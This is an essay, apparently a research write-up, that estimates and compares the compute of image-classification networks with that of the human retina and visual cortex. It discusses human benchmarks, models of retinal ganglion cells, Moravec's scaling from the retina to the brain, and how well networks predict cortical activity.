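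LAION-C is the most useful recent test of this kind. Many photographs on the web are blurred or noisy, so networks trained on billions of them have already seen the distortions used in older tests. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six distortions that networks were unlikely to have seen. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Nineteen students completed a total of 11,400 trials, looking at each image for 2.5 seconds and then choosing one of 16 categories within two seconds. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision networks on the same task, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of it.

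The best networks matched or beat the best students in most conditions. They were far ahead when shapes or stickers hid part of the object, and about equal on mosaics and on images with shifted horizontal strips. People beat every network on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the photograph into bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues compared the best network with the best person in each condition, so the result doesn't show that one network could pass the whole test. A very large vision transformer that they examined more closely scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs, 45% on mosaics and 25% on stickers.

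Networks also now have much less difficulty with ObjectNet. Volkov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a large network that matches images with text, on 18,574 of its photographs. The two gave the same answer for 64% of the photographs, and that answer contradicted the label in only 9% of those cases. Some of those contradictions are due to errors in ObjectNet's labels.

People need to look at some images much longer than others to recognise what they show. In 2023 David Mayo and colleagues measured the shortest exposure at which people could reliably name the object in a photograph, and found that ImageNet and ObjectNet consist mostly of photographs that people recognise quickly. A network can therefore do well on average on these datasets while failing on the photographs that take people longer.

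Extra time matters even more for inspecting an object one has already recognised. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested how well people and AI models count features of animals in altered pictures, such as the legs of an animal with an extra leg. People answered correctly for 50% of the pictures after 0.2 seconds and 94% after two seconds. The AI models averaged about 2%, apparently because they gave the usual number for that animal. All of them could presumably have named the animal, which is all ImageNet tests.

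### Similar scores, different errors

Two observers with the same accuracy may still fail on different images. Researchers measure this with error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both observers are right about an image or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of images, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. κ is 0 at that level of agreement and 1 if they make mistakes on exactly the same images. At a κ of 0.4, they would agree on 89% of images, and the person would be wrong on 46% of the images that the network got wrong, compared with 10% by chance.

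On LAION-C, κ between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues point out that Geirhos's group found the same range for older networks in 2021. Networks became much more accurate between the two studies, but their errors did not become more like people's.

Linsley and colleagues found that in some respects networks have moved away from human vision as they have improved. Networks' predictions of neural activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex got better as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation, and then got worse. EVA-02, which beats people on multi-label ImageNet, predicted this activity about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object. As accuracy rose, networks at first relied more on the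 same parts, but the most accurate ones depended more on other cues, such as background texture.

How much it matters that a network recognises objects differently from people depends on what the comparison is for. In the functional method, the network stands in for a piece of cortex, and it does so less well if it solves the problem in a different way. For an efficiency benchmark, the network only has to perform the task. Carlsmith takes the second view and says that a human-level network needn't make the same mistakes as people. I agree, provided that the test includes photographs in which shortcuts fail. A network that recognises boats by the water around them has solved an easier problem than a person has, and its FLOP count would be low for that reason.

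### What a list of 1,000 labels leaves out

People know far more than 1,000 kinds of object. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 30,000, which its author considered generous. He also cites an estimate that the average person knows about 5,000 faces. People also recognise individual things, such as their own mug.

A longer list of categories adds little compute by itself. The last step of ViT-B/16 compares a list of 768 numbers with stored weights for each category. For 30,000 categories, that takes 23 million MAC, about 0.1% of the 17.6 billion that the network uses on a small image. Recognising a particular mug could work the same way, with one more set of stored weights. Most of the extra compute would come from the earlier layers, which may need to be larger to tell so many things apart.

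SigLIP 2 gives some idea of how much compute a network needs without a fixed list of categories, because it compares a photograph with whatever names the user supplies. On the categories that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, one version scored 86.8%, compared with 90.0% for EVA-02. That version of SigLIP 2 has about 400 million weights and cuts the image into 576 patches, so it uses about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per image. This is about 200 times as much as EfficientNet-B2 uses, although SigLIP 2's designers weren't trying to minimise compute on ImageNet.

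Resolution is easier to adjust for. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while each eye has about a million retinal ganglion cells. Carlsmith suggests multiplying the network's compute by ten to cover the difference. But some networks in the earlier table, such as CoAtNet-7, already take images of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 786,000 numbers. Multiplying their compute by ten would adjust for resolution twice.

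Adversarial images are harder to deal with. Someone who has a network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the scores, then change every pixel very slightly to favour a wrong answer. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the network may now call a school bus an ostrich. Nobody can do this calculation for a brain, so people have never faced an equally well-informed attacker, and Carlsmith describes human vulnerability to such attacks as an open question. He still counts the networks' vulnerability as a reason to doubt that they perform at human level.

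Training a network on such images can make it more resistant without changing its inference compute. Linsley and colleagues found that, of the networks they tested, a ResNet-50 trained this way relied on the parts of the image most similar to those people rely on. They also found that more accurate networks matched people less well. Carlsmith thought estimating the compute needed for human-like resistance would require a difficult extrapolation, and none of these studies includes one.

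Some unaltered photographs also fool networks. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 of them, but Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 have wrong labels, so even a perfect observer would be marked wrong on some.

Finally, a classifier labels an image without locating the objects in it. Carlsmith notes that EfficientDet-D7, which finds and outlines every object in a scene, uses about 300 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2. People do this task without apparent effort, but how much of it the comparison should include depends on which part of the brain the network is being compared with.

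### Choosing the test, the viewing time and the network

A fair comparison should state the test and how long people could view each image, and then use the network that needs the least compute to do at least as well as they did. Accurate networks often use more compute than they need. CoAtNet-2 and ViT-L/16 are within a percentage point of each other in top-1 accuracy, but ViT-L/16 uses 23 times as much compute, so choosing it would make the ratio of brain to network compute 23 times lower for no good reason.

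The table applies this rule to the tests above, using the networks with a FLOP count. Other networks may well pass with less compute.

| Test | Viewing time | Human result | Network | FLOP per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | about a minute on average | 94.9%, one annotator | EfficientNet-B2 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 16 categories, undistorted | 200 ms, then a mask | over 5 points below the networks | networks of about ResNet-50's generation | about 10¹⁰ |
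| Multi-label ImageNet, middle of five labellers | unlimited | 95.7% | CoAtNet-2, probably | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Multi-label ImageNet, best labeller | unlimited | 97.4% | EVA-02 | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| 16 categories, new distortions (LAION-C) | 2.5 s | best of 19 students | large transformers, in most conditions | up to about 10¹² |

Shankar and colleagues found that networks typically score 8.9 points higher on multi-label accuracy than on top-1, which would put CoAtNet-2 at 96%. The gap is smaller for more accurate networks, so 94% may be closer, but both figures are within the range of the five labellers. For the EVA-02 entry, I assume the large version that Kisel and colleagues tested, which has the same shape as ViT-L and cuts a 448-pixel image into 1,024 patches. The formula for transformer layers then gives about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

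Matching the best labeller's score therefore takes about 350 times as much compute as passing the old five-guess test, while matching an ordinary trained labeller takes only about 15 times as much. Carlsmith based his middle allowance for EfficientNet-B2's shortcomings, a factor of 100, on BiT-L, which uses about that many times more compute and does better on ObjectNet. Given these newer results, his highest allowance, a factor of 1,000, looks like a reasonable upper value for naming objects in photographs.

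Viewing time can cancel out most of the difference in compute between networks. The usual calculation combines the accuracy of an annotator who spent a minute on each photograph with the speed of people who recognise ten images a second, though no one in these experiments did both. At ten images a second, EfficientNet-B2 uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and EVA-02 would use 7 × 10¹². At the annotator's pace of one photograph a minute, EVA-02 would use only 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, slightly less than EfficientNet-B2 uses at ten images a second. But the annotator spent much of that minute searching a list and studying examples, so counting all of it as recognition by the visual cortex would understate the compute a network needs.

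The tests with 16 categories are a better basis for comparison with the ventral stream than the 5% figure. They suggest about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image for ordinary photographs and up to about 10¹² for badly distorted ones, which is 10¹¹ to 10¹³ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The upper figure is less certain because the students in the distortion test had 2.5 seconds per image, and people given only 200 milliseconds would probably have done worse. None of these studies measured how well people can sort photographs into 1,000 categories after a single glance. I expect they would score well below 95% accuracy, in which case a network smaller than EfficientNet-B2 might be enough.

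## Estimating how much the retina computes

The comparison also requires an estimate of how much the nervous system computes, and attempts to make one often start with the retina. The Caltech biologist Markus Meister says it is probably the best understood part of the brain (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, 2019). Experimenters control exactly what light falls on it, signals flow through it almost entirely in one direction, and its job is easy to state. Even so, the main estimates of its computation range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a literal reading of one of them gives 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

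### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treats each of the million ganglion cells as a detector that watches one patch of the image for an edge or for movement. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

10⁶ ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

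An instruction isn't quite a FLOP, since it may only move a number or compare two, but the difference matters little at this level of precision. The other inputs are just as rough. Moravec chose ten images a second because people can't tell frames apart at higher rates, though he acknowledged that they notice flicker up to about 50 flashes a second. Two years later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he estimated that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions. With 300 instructions and 50 images a second, the same method gives 1.5 × 10¹⁰ instructions a second.

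Even so, this method was more careful than Moravec's from the early 1970s, which counted switching events without measuring what the switching achieved.

Carlsmith lists several functions of the retina, besides detecting edges and movement, that Moravec's calculation omits. The wave of activity set off by a moving object's image would lag behind the object because photoreceptors are slow, but circuits in the retina compensate for the delay. If a light flashes regularly and then stops, some ganglion cells fire when the next flash was due. The retina also adapts to ambient light, which varies by a factor of about a billion over a day, while a neuron's firing rate can vary by only about a factor of 100. It also suppresses signals during rapid eye movements, when the image sweeps across it too fast to be useful.

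These functions may not add much computation. Meister says a model with three variables gets light adaptation about 80% right, and he expects the immediate processing of the image to account for most of the computation. Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if the missing functions multiplied Moravec's figure by 10,000 or more, but the more recent estimates are at least 10,000 times Moravec's.

### Networks fitted to recorded cells

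The newer estimates come from recordings of ganglion cells. Researchers place a retina on a grid of electrodes, show it a film and record when the cells fire. They then train a network to predict each cell's firing from the film.

Niru Maheswaranathan, Stephen Baccus and colleagues did this at Stanford with tiger salamanders, in work that they released in 2019 and published in the journal *Neuron* in 2023. Their films showed photographs of natural scenes that jittered slightly and jumped once a second, to imitate eye movements. The network has three layers. Every 10 milliseconds it takes in the last 40 frames, each 50 by 50 pixels, and predicts how strongly a cell will fire. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) includes a count of its operations:

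| Layer | MAC | FLOP per 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 frames × 15 × 15 pixels × 36 × 36 positions × 8 filters | 187 million |
| Second | 8 maps × 11 × 11 × 26 × 26 positions × 8 filters | 10.5 million |
| Output for one ganglion cell | 8 maps × 26 × 26 | 0.01 million |

The total is 197 million FLOP per step. At 100 steps a second, the network uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the output of a single cell. Running a separate network for each of the million ganglion cells in a human retina would take 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

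Running a separate network for each cell would be extremely wasteful, because only the output layer depends on which cell the network is predicting. The first two layers produce maps that every cell in the patch can use. Baccus's experiments typically involved 5 to 15 cells, but he could easily imagine one network covering 2,500, the number of pixels in a frame. The whole network would then use 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 9 million per cell. Covering a million cells would take 400 of these networks, which would use about 10¹³ FLOP/s in total.

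Carlsmith uses this figure but says he is unsure how many cells to assume. The physical size of the patch suggests that 2,500 is about right. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec, 2025), which reused the salamander recordings, gives the width of a pixel as 50 micrometres, so a frame is 2.5 millimetres wide and covers 6.25 square millimetres. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's figure of 2,500 square millimetres for the area of the human retina, which is enough for 400 patches with an average of 2,500 ganglion cells in each. In practice the patches would have to overlap, and the centre of the human retina, where the cells are crowded together, would need finer pixels than a salamander's retina does.

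*Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* (Batty, Merel and colleagues, 2017) describes a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next and so doesn't need to process a stack of old frames each time. It has two layers of 50 units and takes in a patch of 31 by 31 pixels. Each step uses about 55,000 MAC, or 1.1 × 10⁵ FLOP, so at 1,200 steps a second the network uses about 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how the compute would grow with the number of cells, so he assigned a whole network to each one, which brings the retina to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If one run of the network could serve ten neighbouring cells, the total would be 10¹³ FLOP/s, the same as for the salamander network.

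### How accurate the retina models are

Ganglion cells don't fire identically each time the same film is shown, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. Baccus said that his group's predictions correlated with the cells' responses 85–90% as well as the responses correlated with each other across repeated showings. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so the predictions explained 72–81% of the variance that any model could explain. Carlsmith gives about 80% for Batty and colleagues' network.

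Later networks have come closer to the limit. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (Azeglio, 2025) used filters that multiply neighbouring pixels together as well as add them. The best predictions reached a correlation of 0.75, against 0.80 for the retina's agreement with itself, and the network needed half as much training data as standard designs.

High accuracy on one film doesn't guarantee that the model works in general. By 2020, Baccus's group had not really tested it in dim light or with sudden changes in brightness, and had not checked whether it reproduced correlations between cells, which most researchers think carry information. Baccus also pointed out that an average score can hide a serious failure, since a model that misses a tiger in the bushes might have almost the same correlation score as one that detects it.

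E.J. Chichilnisky, a Stanford neuroscientist who is developing an artificial retina, was more cautious than Baccus, who thought full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes were in sight. Chichilnisky said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020) that researchers were "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code in every condition. Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell, which do very different things, and individual people's retinas may use different codes. His laboratory had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, half as many as in one human retina, and he thought even this might not be enough data.

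Gogliettino, Cooler and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling responses of macaque and human retinal ganglion cells to natural images*, applied convolutional networks to human cells, which reduces the concern that results from salamanders may not apply to humans. *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks* describes recordings from 57 primate cells in light so dim that their responses depended mainly on rods, the photoreceptors that work at night. Adding a model of how photoreceptors adapt improved a neural network's predictions. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation*, compared natural films with random noise and concluded that the retina adapts to the statistics of the images it receives. A network fitted to one kind of film may therefore be poor at predicting the retina's responses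 to another.

A working implant would be a more direct test, since a patient could say whether the signals made sense. Meister says people with retinal implants remain functionally blind, but he attributes this to the electrodes, which stimulate many nerve fibres at once. Researchers generally agree that they could compute adequate signals if they could deliver each one to the right fibre.

### Why the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000

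Moravec's figure amounts to 1,000 operations a second for each ganglion cell, while the shared salamander network uses about 9 million, or about 9,000 times as many. The network updates its output 100 times a second instead of ten, which accounts for a factor of 10, and uses 40 frames where an edge detector needs only one, which adds a factor of 40. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from the later layers and from filters that cover 225 pixels, with eight at each position.

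Some of the extra work seems necessary for predicting when cells fire. Meister says the retina's immediate response to an image takes place over tens of milliseconds, so ten updates a second would blur it. Older frames also matter, because a burst of firing usually comes 80 to 120 milliseconds after the scene changes. When Dobek and colleagues cut the input from 40 frames to 20, which would nearly halve the computation, the correlation fell from 0.57–0.59 to 0.50–0.55.

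Other parts of the network's computation look avoidable. The monitor in the salamander experiments showed only 30 new frames a second, but the network takes in a frame every 10 milliseconds, so about two thirds of its input frames are repeats. Adding together the weights for identical frames could cut the first layer's multiplications by about two thirds without changing the network's predictions. Baccus thought his networks could probably be simpler if they included some of the nonlinear mechanisms found in real cells.

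The two methods also set different tasks. A robot's edge detector only has to find edges, while a network fitted to recordings has to reproduce the strength and timing of every burst, including details that may not affect what a person sees. Chichilnisky says nobody knows which inaccuracies matter, or when to stop refining a model.

Carlsmith has another reason to suspect that the retina networks are larger than necessary. The 2,500-cell network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s on black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, running at ten images a second, uses about the same amount of compute on colour images with 60 times as many input values, and it both detects edges and names the object. It therefore seems unlikely that a patch with a four-hundredth of the retina's ganglion cells needs as much compute.

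The comparison is less one-sided per output, however. The retina network makes 100 predictions a second, so each one takes about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what the classifier uses on an image. The classifier also does only part of the retina's job, because it doesn't account for time and so can't detect motion or predict when a neuron will fire.

### Smaller models of the retina

In 2020 researchers were still trying to make retina networks accurate, and Carlsmith knew of no strong evidence about how large they had to be. Bigger networks generally predict better, so the size of a published model mostly reflects what its designers chose to build. People who want to run a model in an implant have a reason to look for smaller ones, since Chichilnisky notes that large networks need hardware that uses a lot of power.

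Dobek and colleagues compared the salamander network with two kinds of recurrent network based on differential equations, with implants in mind. The new networks had about 50,000 to 60,000 weights, between a fifth and an eighth as many as the original. On the three sets of recordings, the better of the two reached correlations of 0.48, 0.57 and 0.53, compared with 0.57, 0.59 and 0.59 for the original. The new networks estimated the strength of firing more accurately but its timing less accurately, and they ran faster on a graphics chip.

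The smaller networks probably do use less compute than the original, although the number of weights can be a misleading guide to compute. Removing 20 frames from the input removes 36,000 weights from the original network and only 2,880 from the smaller ones. The first layer must therefore use 1,800 weights per frame in the original and 144 in the smaller networks, where it does about a twelfth as many multiplications at each position. The first layer accounts for 95% of the original network's compute.

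However, this study compared a few designs rather than searching for the smallest network that reaches a given accuracy. Dobek and colleagues describe their results as very close to the published ones, but their version of the Stanford group's network scored well below the correlation of over 0.7 that Carlsmith quotes for the original. Reducing the networks' compute several-fold would still leave most of the gap between them and Moravec's estimate. Researchers have gone further in simplifying models of the visual cortex. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes two-layer models of cells in V1.

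The simplest models of a ganglion cell apply one filter to the recent film and then pass the result through a fixed curve. Researchers still use these linear-nonlinear models, for example on 172 marmoset cells in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*. If the filter covers 15 by 15 pixels and 40 frames, it takes 9,000 MAC per step, or 1.8 million FLOP/s at 100 steps a second. A program can do the same calculation with fewer operations if the filter has one spatial pattern that only grows and fades over time. It can apply the pattern to each new frame once, store the result, and combine the last 40 results. This takes 265 MAC per step, or 53,000 FLOP/s. For a million cells, the total is about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, only 50 times Moravec's figure.

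Such a model is too simple for natural scenes. According to the review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), two layers are often enough for still images that flash on and off, but moving scenes seem to require at least three. Some ganglion cells respond to details smaller than the area they seem to cover. A single filter would average these details away.

A count of synapses gives another intermediate figure. Meister thinks a model of the whole retina would need at most one simple model neuron per cell. Baccus gives a similar estimate and doubts that the cells' branches or ion channels need detailed simulation. If each of the retina's synapses, about a billion by Sarpeshkar's count, takes one MAC every 10 milliseconds, the total is 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar's own estimate is at least 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, because he assumes only 12 updates a second. Carlsmith couldn't find the source of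 the billion figure, so both estimates are uncertain. But both suggest that 10¹³ FLOP/s is more than the retina needs, while 10⁹ probably covers only part of what it does.

### From the retina to the whole brain

To turn a figure for the retina into one for the brain, Moravec multiplied it by the ratio of their sizes. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ operations a second. Carlsmith repeated the calculation with five measures of size and all three estimates for the retina:

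| Measure | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander network's 10¹³ | From Batty and colleagues' 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
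| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Overall range | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

The choice of measure changes the brain estimate by up to a factor of 1,000, and the choice of retina model by 100,000. A retina estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶, which ignores that neighbouring cells can share a network, would give between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 2 × 10²² for the brain.

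Even the size of the retina is uncertain. Moravec estimates its mass at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams, which explains the wide range for mass. Rounding also affects Moravec's figure of 100,000 for the ratio of brain to retina size. In 1998 he described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times that size, so a ratio of 100,000 requires a considerably smaller retina.

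In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to Moravec's switch from neuron count to volume, arguing that volume is a poor guide because the tissues have different structures and constraints. He wrote that the brain, with 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, so Moravec's figure for the brain might be one or two orders of magnitude "too small". But multiplying Moravec's retina figure of 10⁹ by Sandberg's ratio gives 10¹² to 10¹³, which would make Moravec's 10¹⁴ for the brain too large. Carlsmith also considers 10¹² neurons too high for a human brain.

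Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same energy and materials. He therefore expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He suggested that a single neuron with 10,000 synapses might do as much as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. Scaling by volume assumes that an average neuron in the brain does 100 times as much computation as one in the retina, since 10¹⁴ operations a second spread over the brain's 100 billion neurons is 1,000 each, while a billion spread over the retina's 100 million is ten each.

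Moravec's argument for preferring volume is reasonable, since retinal neurons are unusually small and closely packed. But it depends on evolution having made the retina and the rest of the brain equally efficient, which he admitted might not be true. The retina's circuits may be more efficient than average, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, in which case 10¹⁴ is too high. Or the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be transparent, may have better-arranged circuits, which would make 10¹⁴ too low. Sandberg favoured the second possibility because the retina has to be a flat sheet, which lengthens its connections, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power.

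Sandberg also offered an estimate that doesn't use the retina. He assumed that the cortex has about 10⁸ columns of cells, that each column connects to 1% of the others, and that each of the resulting 10¹⁴ links carries 100 spikes a second. At one instruction per spike, this comes to 10¹⁶ instructions a second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec wasn't persuaded, because by then he thought that the arrangement of the parts made a count of switching events nearly useless.

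Retina specialists are fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the brain, though their reservations differ. Meister doesn't think the retina is especially simple, since it probably has about a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. He would treat the scaled figure as an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. A machine that matched human performance might need less compute, because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent a single quantity and silicon doesn't have to.

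When Open Philanthropy asked Baccus whether neurons in the cortex and the retina would need similar amounts of compute, he answered "maybe" and thought that a comparison by volume might work. His main concern was that cortical areas constantly send feedback to each other, while the retina behaves almost like a one-way circuit. If this feedback makes the exact timing of spikes important, a model that averages firing over 10 milliseconds could be inadequate. Cortical neurons can also have tens of thousands of inputs, far more than retinal neurons have.

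Chichilnisky thinks it is very reasonable to start by assuming that the rest of the brain is like the retina. In his experience, neuroscientists discover something in the retina and then find it in the brain 20 to 40 years later, as happened with the importance of different cell types. He expects experience to change the brain's circuits more than the retina's, but considers this a difference of degree. He also said in 2020 that there were not yet enough data to determine how much detail a model of the retina needs, and that there would not be for a while.

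Carlsmith treats the estimates from the retina networks as weak evidence that the brain needs more than the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s he gets from counting synapses. They may be even weaker evidence than he suggests. Their lower end, 10¹⁶, is within his range, and they exceed it mostly by assuming that the retina needs 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Much of that compute reflects researchers' choices in building their networks. Applying the same scaling factors to 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the salamander network's figure, gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

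## Choosing the brain region and the share of its work that counts

People recognise objects mostly with the cortex, so comparing networks with the visual cortex avoids the long extrapolation from the retina. This comparison requires choosing which areas to count, since several take part in recognising an object, and choosing a task share, the fraction of those areas' computation that goes into recognising objects. Neuron estimates range from 280 million for V1 alone to 10 billion for the whole visual cortex, and the task share could plausibly be 1% or more than half.

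### How many neurons the visual areas have

Human V1 has 140 million neurons in each hemisphere, or 280 million in all, according to a 1995 count. That is about 40 for every neuron in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays visual signals to V1. V1 takes up about 11 cubic centimetres, a little under 1% of the brain's volume.

Carlsmith suspects the 1995 count is too low, perhaps by a factor of ten, because newer counts in chimpanzees are much higher. One team found 675 million neurons in a chimpanzee's entire V1, and another found 737 million in one hemisphere alone. Carlsmith assumes a person's cortex has about twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, which gives between 1.4 and 2.9 billion for human V1. The second team also counted about 400 million neurons in one hemisphere of V2, which would mean about 1.6 billion in human V2.

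Carlsmith found no good count of the neurons in the visual cortex as a whole and uses a rough figure of 1 to 10 billion. The low end is hard to reconcile with the chimpanzee data, since V2 alone would exceed it. The high end would be more than half of all the neurons in the cortex. Carlsmith thinks that is too many, judging by pictures of the brain, although neurons in the visual areas are unusually dense. In chimpanzees, they are up to 3.5 times as dense in V1 as elsewhere in the cortex.

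| Region | Neurons | Share of the cortex's 16 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| V1, 1995 count | 0.28 billion | 2% |
| V1, scaled up from chimpanzees | 1.4 to 2.9 billion | 8% to 18% |
| V1 and V2, scaled up from chimpanzees | 3.0 to 4.5 billion | 18% to 28% |
| All visual cortex, Carlsmith's ballpark | 1 to 10 billion | 6% to 63% |

Carlsmith gives no separate figures for V4 or IT. The ventral stream includes V1 and V2, so the chimpanzee-based figures imply that it has more than 3 billion neurons.

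Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019) that the brain dedicates roughly half of its hardware to vision, a higher share than most of these figures. He can't mean half of the brain's neurons, because only 16 billion of its roughly 100 billion are in the cortex. Half of the cortex's neurons would be 8 billion, near the top of Carlsmith's range.

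### V1, IT or the whole ventral stream

Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested V1 to Carlsmith as a cautious choice, because image classifiers plausibly do some of the work of later areas too. Counting only V1 leaves that work out of the brain's side of the comparison, which lowers the compute ratio and reduces the risk of exaggerating the network's efficiency. In the functional method, the same choice raises the estimate of the whole brain's compute, because it equates the network's compute with that of a smaller piece of tissue.

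V1 can't identify objects by itself. An object's identity becomes easy to read from neural activity only in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some cells respond to faces and others to particular combinations of shapes. But counting IT alone would leave out too much, because IT works on signals that V1, V2 and V4 have already processed, while a network has to start from pixels.

The whole ventral stream is the closest match to a classifier, since its input resembles an image and its output resembles a label. The rest of the visual cortex includes areas such as V5, which specialises in motion and contributes little to naming a still photograph. Counting the entire visual cortex makes most sense for people who, like Kording, doubt that the cortex divides its work so neatly.

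### Testing whether networks work like the cortex

The functional method assumes that a network does roughly what a piece of cortex does. Researchers test this by showing the same pictures to a network and a monkey. They find the weighted combination of unit activities in one network layer that best predicts a neuron's firing, then check the prediction on pictures they didn't use for the fitting.

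Cortical neurons, like ganglion cells, respond a little differently to each showing of the same picture. By repeating pictures, researchers estimate how much of the variance depends on the picture. They call this part explainable variance and score the model on it alone:

fraction of explainable variance explained = variance that the model predicts ÷ variance that depends on the picture

If the picture accounts for 28% of the variance in a neuron's firing and a model predicts half of that, the model scores 50% but predicts only 14% of the total variance.

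In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues tested a network trained to categorise objects but never fitted to neural data. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the next best model they tried. The layer before it predicted 51.7% in V4, more than the top or bottom layer did, so the order of the layers matched the order of the areas. In a later experiment that Carlsmith cites, another group used a network to design images that made chosen V4 neurons fire more than any natural picture did. Using a network to control neurons in this way provides stronger evidence than a correlation.

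Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, ran the test on V1. Two macaques kept their eyes on a fixed point while a screen showed photographs, and textures made from them, for 60 milliseconds each. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes between 40 and 100 milliseconds after each picture appeared. They kept the 166 neurons for which the picture accounted for at least 15% of the variance in spike count. The paper's results section gives the original number of neurons as 262, but its methods section gives 307.

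They compared four main models:

| Model of V1 | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| One filter per neuron, followed by a fixed curve | 16.3% |
| A bank of standard edge filters | 45.6% |
| A three-layer network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| The fifth layer of VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs | 51.6% |

VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers. The first predicted only 31%, and predictions improved up to the fifth layer and then got steadily worse, roughly as expected if V1 is an early stage in a long process. But the edge filters, which were not trained to recognise anything, came within six percentage points of VGG-19. The result shows that classifiers develop features similar to V1's, though it is much weaker evidence that V1 itself works on recognising objects.

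A follow-up study, *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (Cadena et al., 2024), compared V1 with V4 using 23 networks trained on different tasks, some about what things are and others about geometry or depth. Networks trained to classify by meaning predicted V4 activity best, while the choice of task mattered less for V1. This supports counting a larger share of V4's work than of V1's as object recognition. Even in V4, though, networks trained on other tasks explained some activity that no single classification network did.

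Neuroscientists disagree about what a good prediction proves. Kate Storrs, a vision researcher at Justus Liebig University, describes the dispute in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020*. Critics argue that a good model of the visual system should learn the same features as the neurons, without anyone having to recombine and reweight them. In the VGG-19 model of V1, for example, Cadena and colleagues fitted about 25,600 weights for each neuron and had to push most of them towards zero to get good predictions. Defenders reply that the exact feature each neuron responds to is probably arbitrary, since even two people's brains don't match neuron for neuron.

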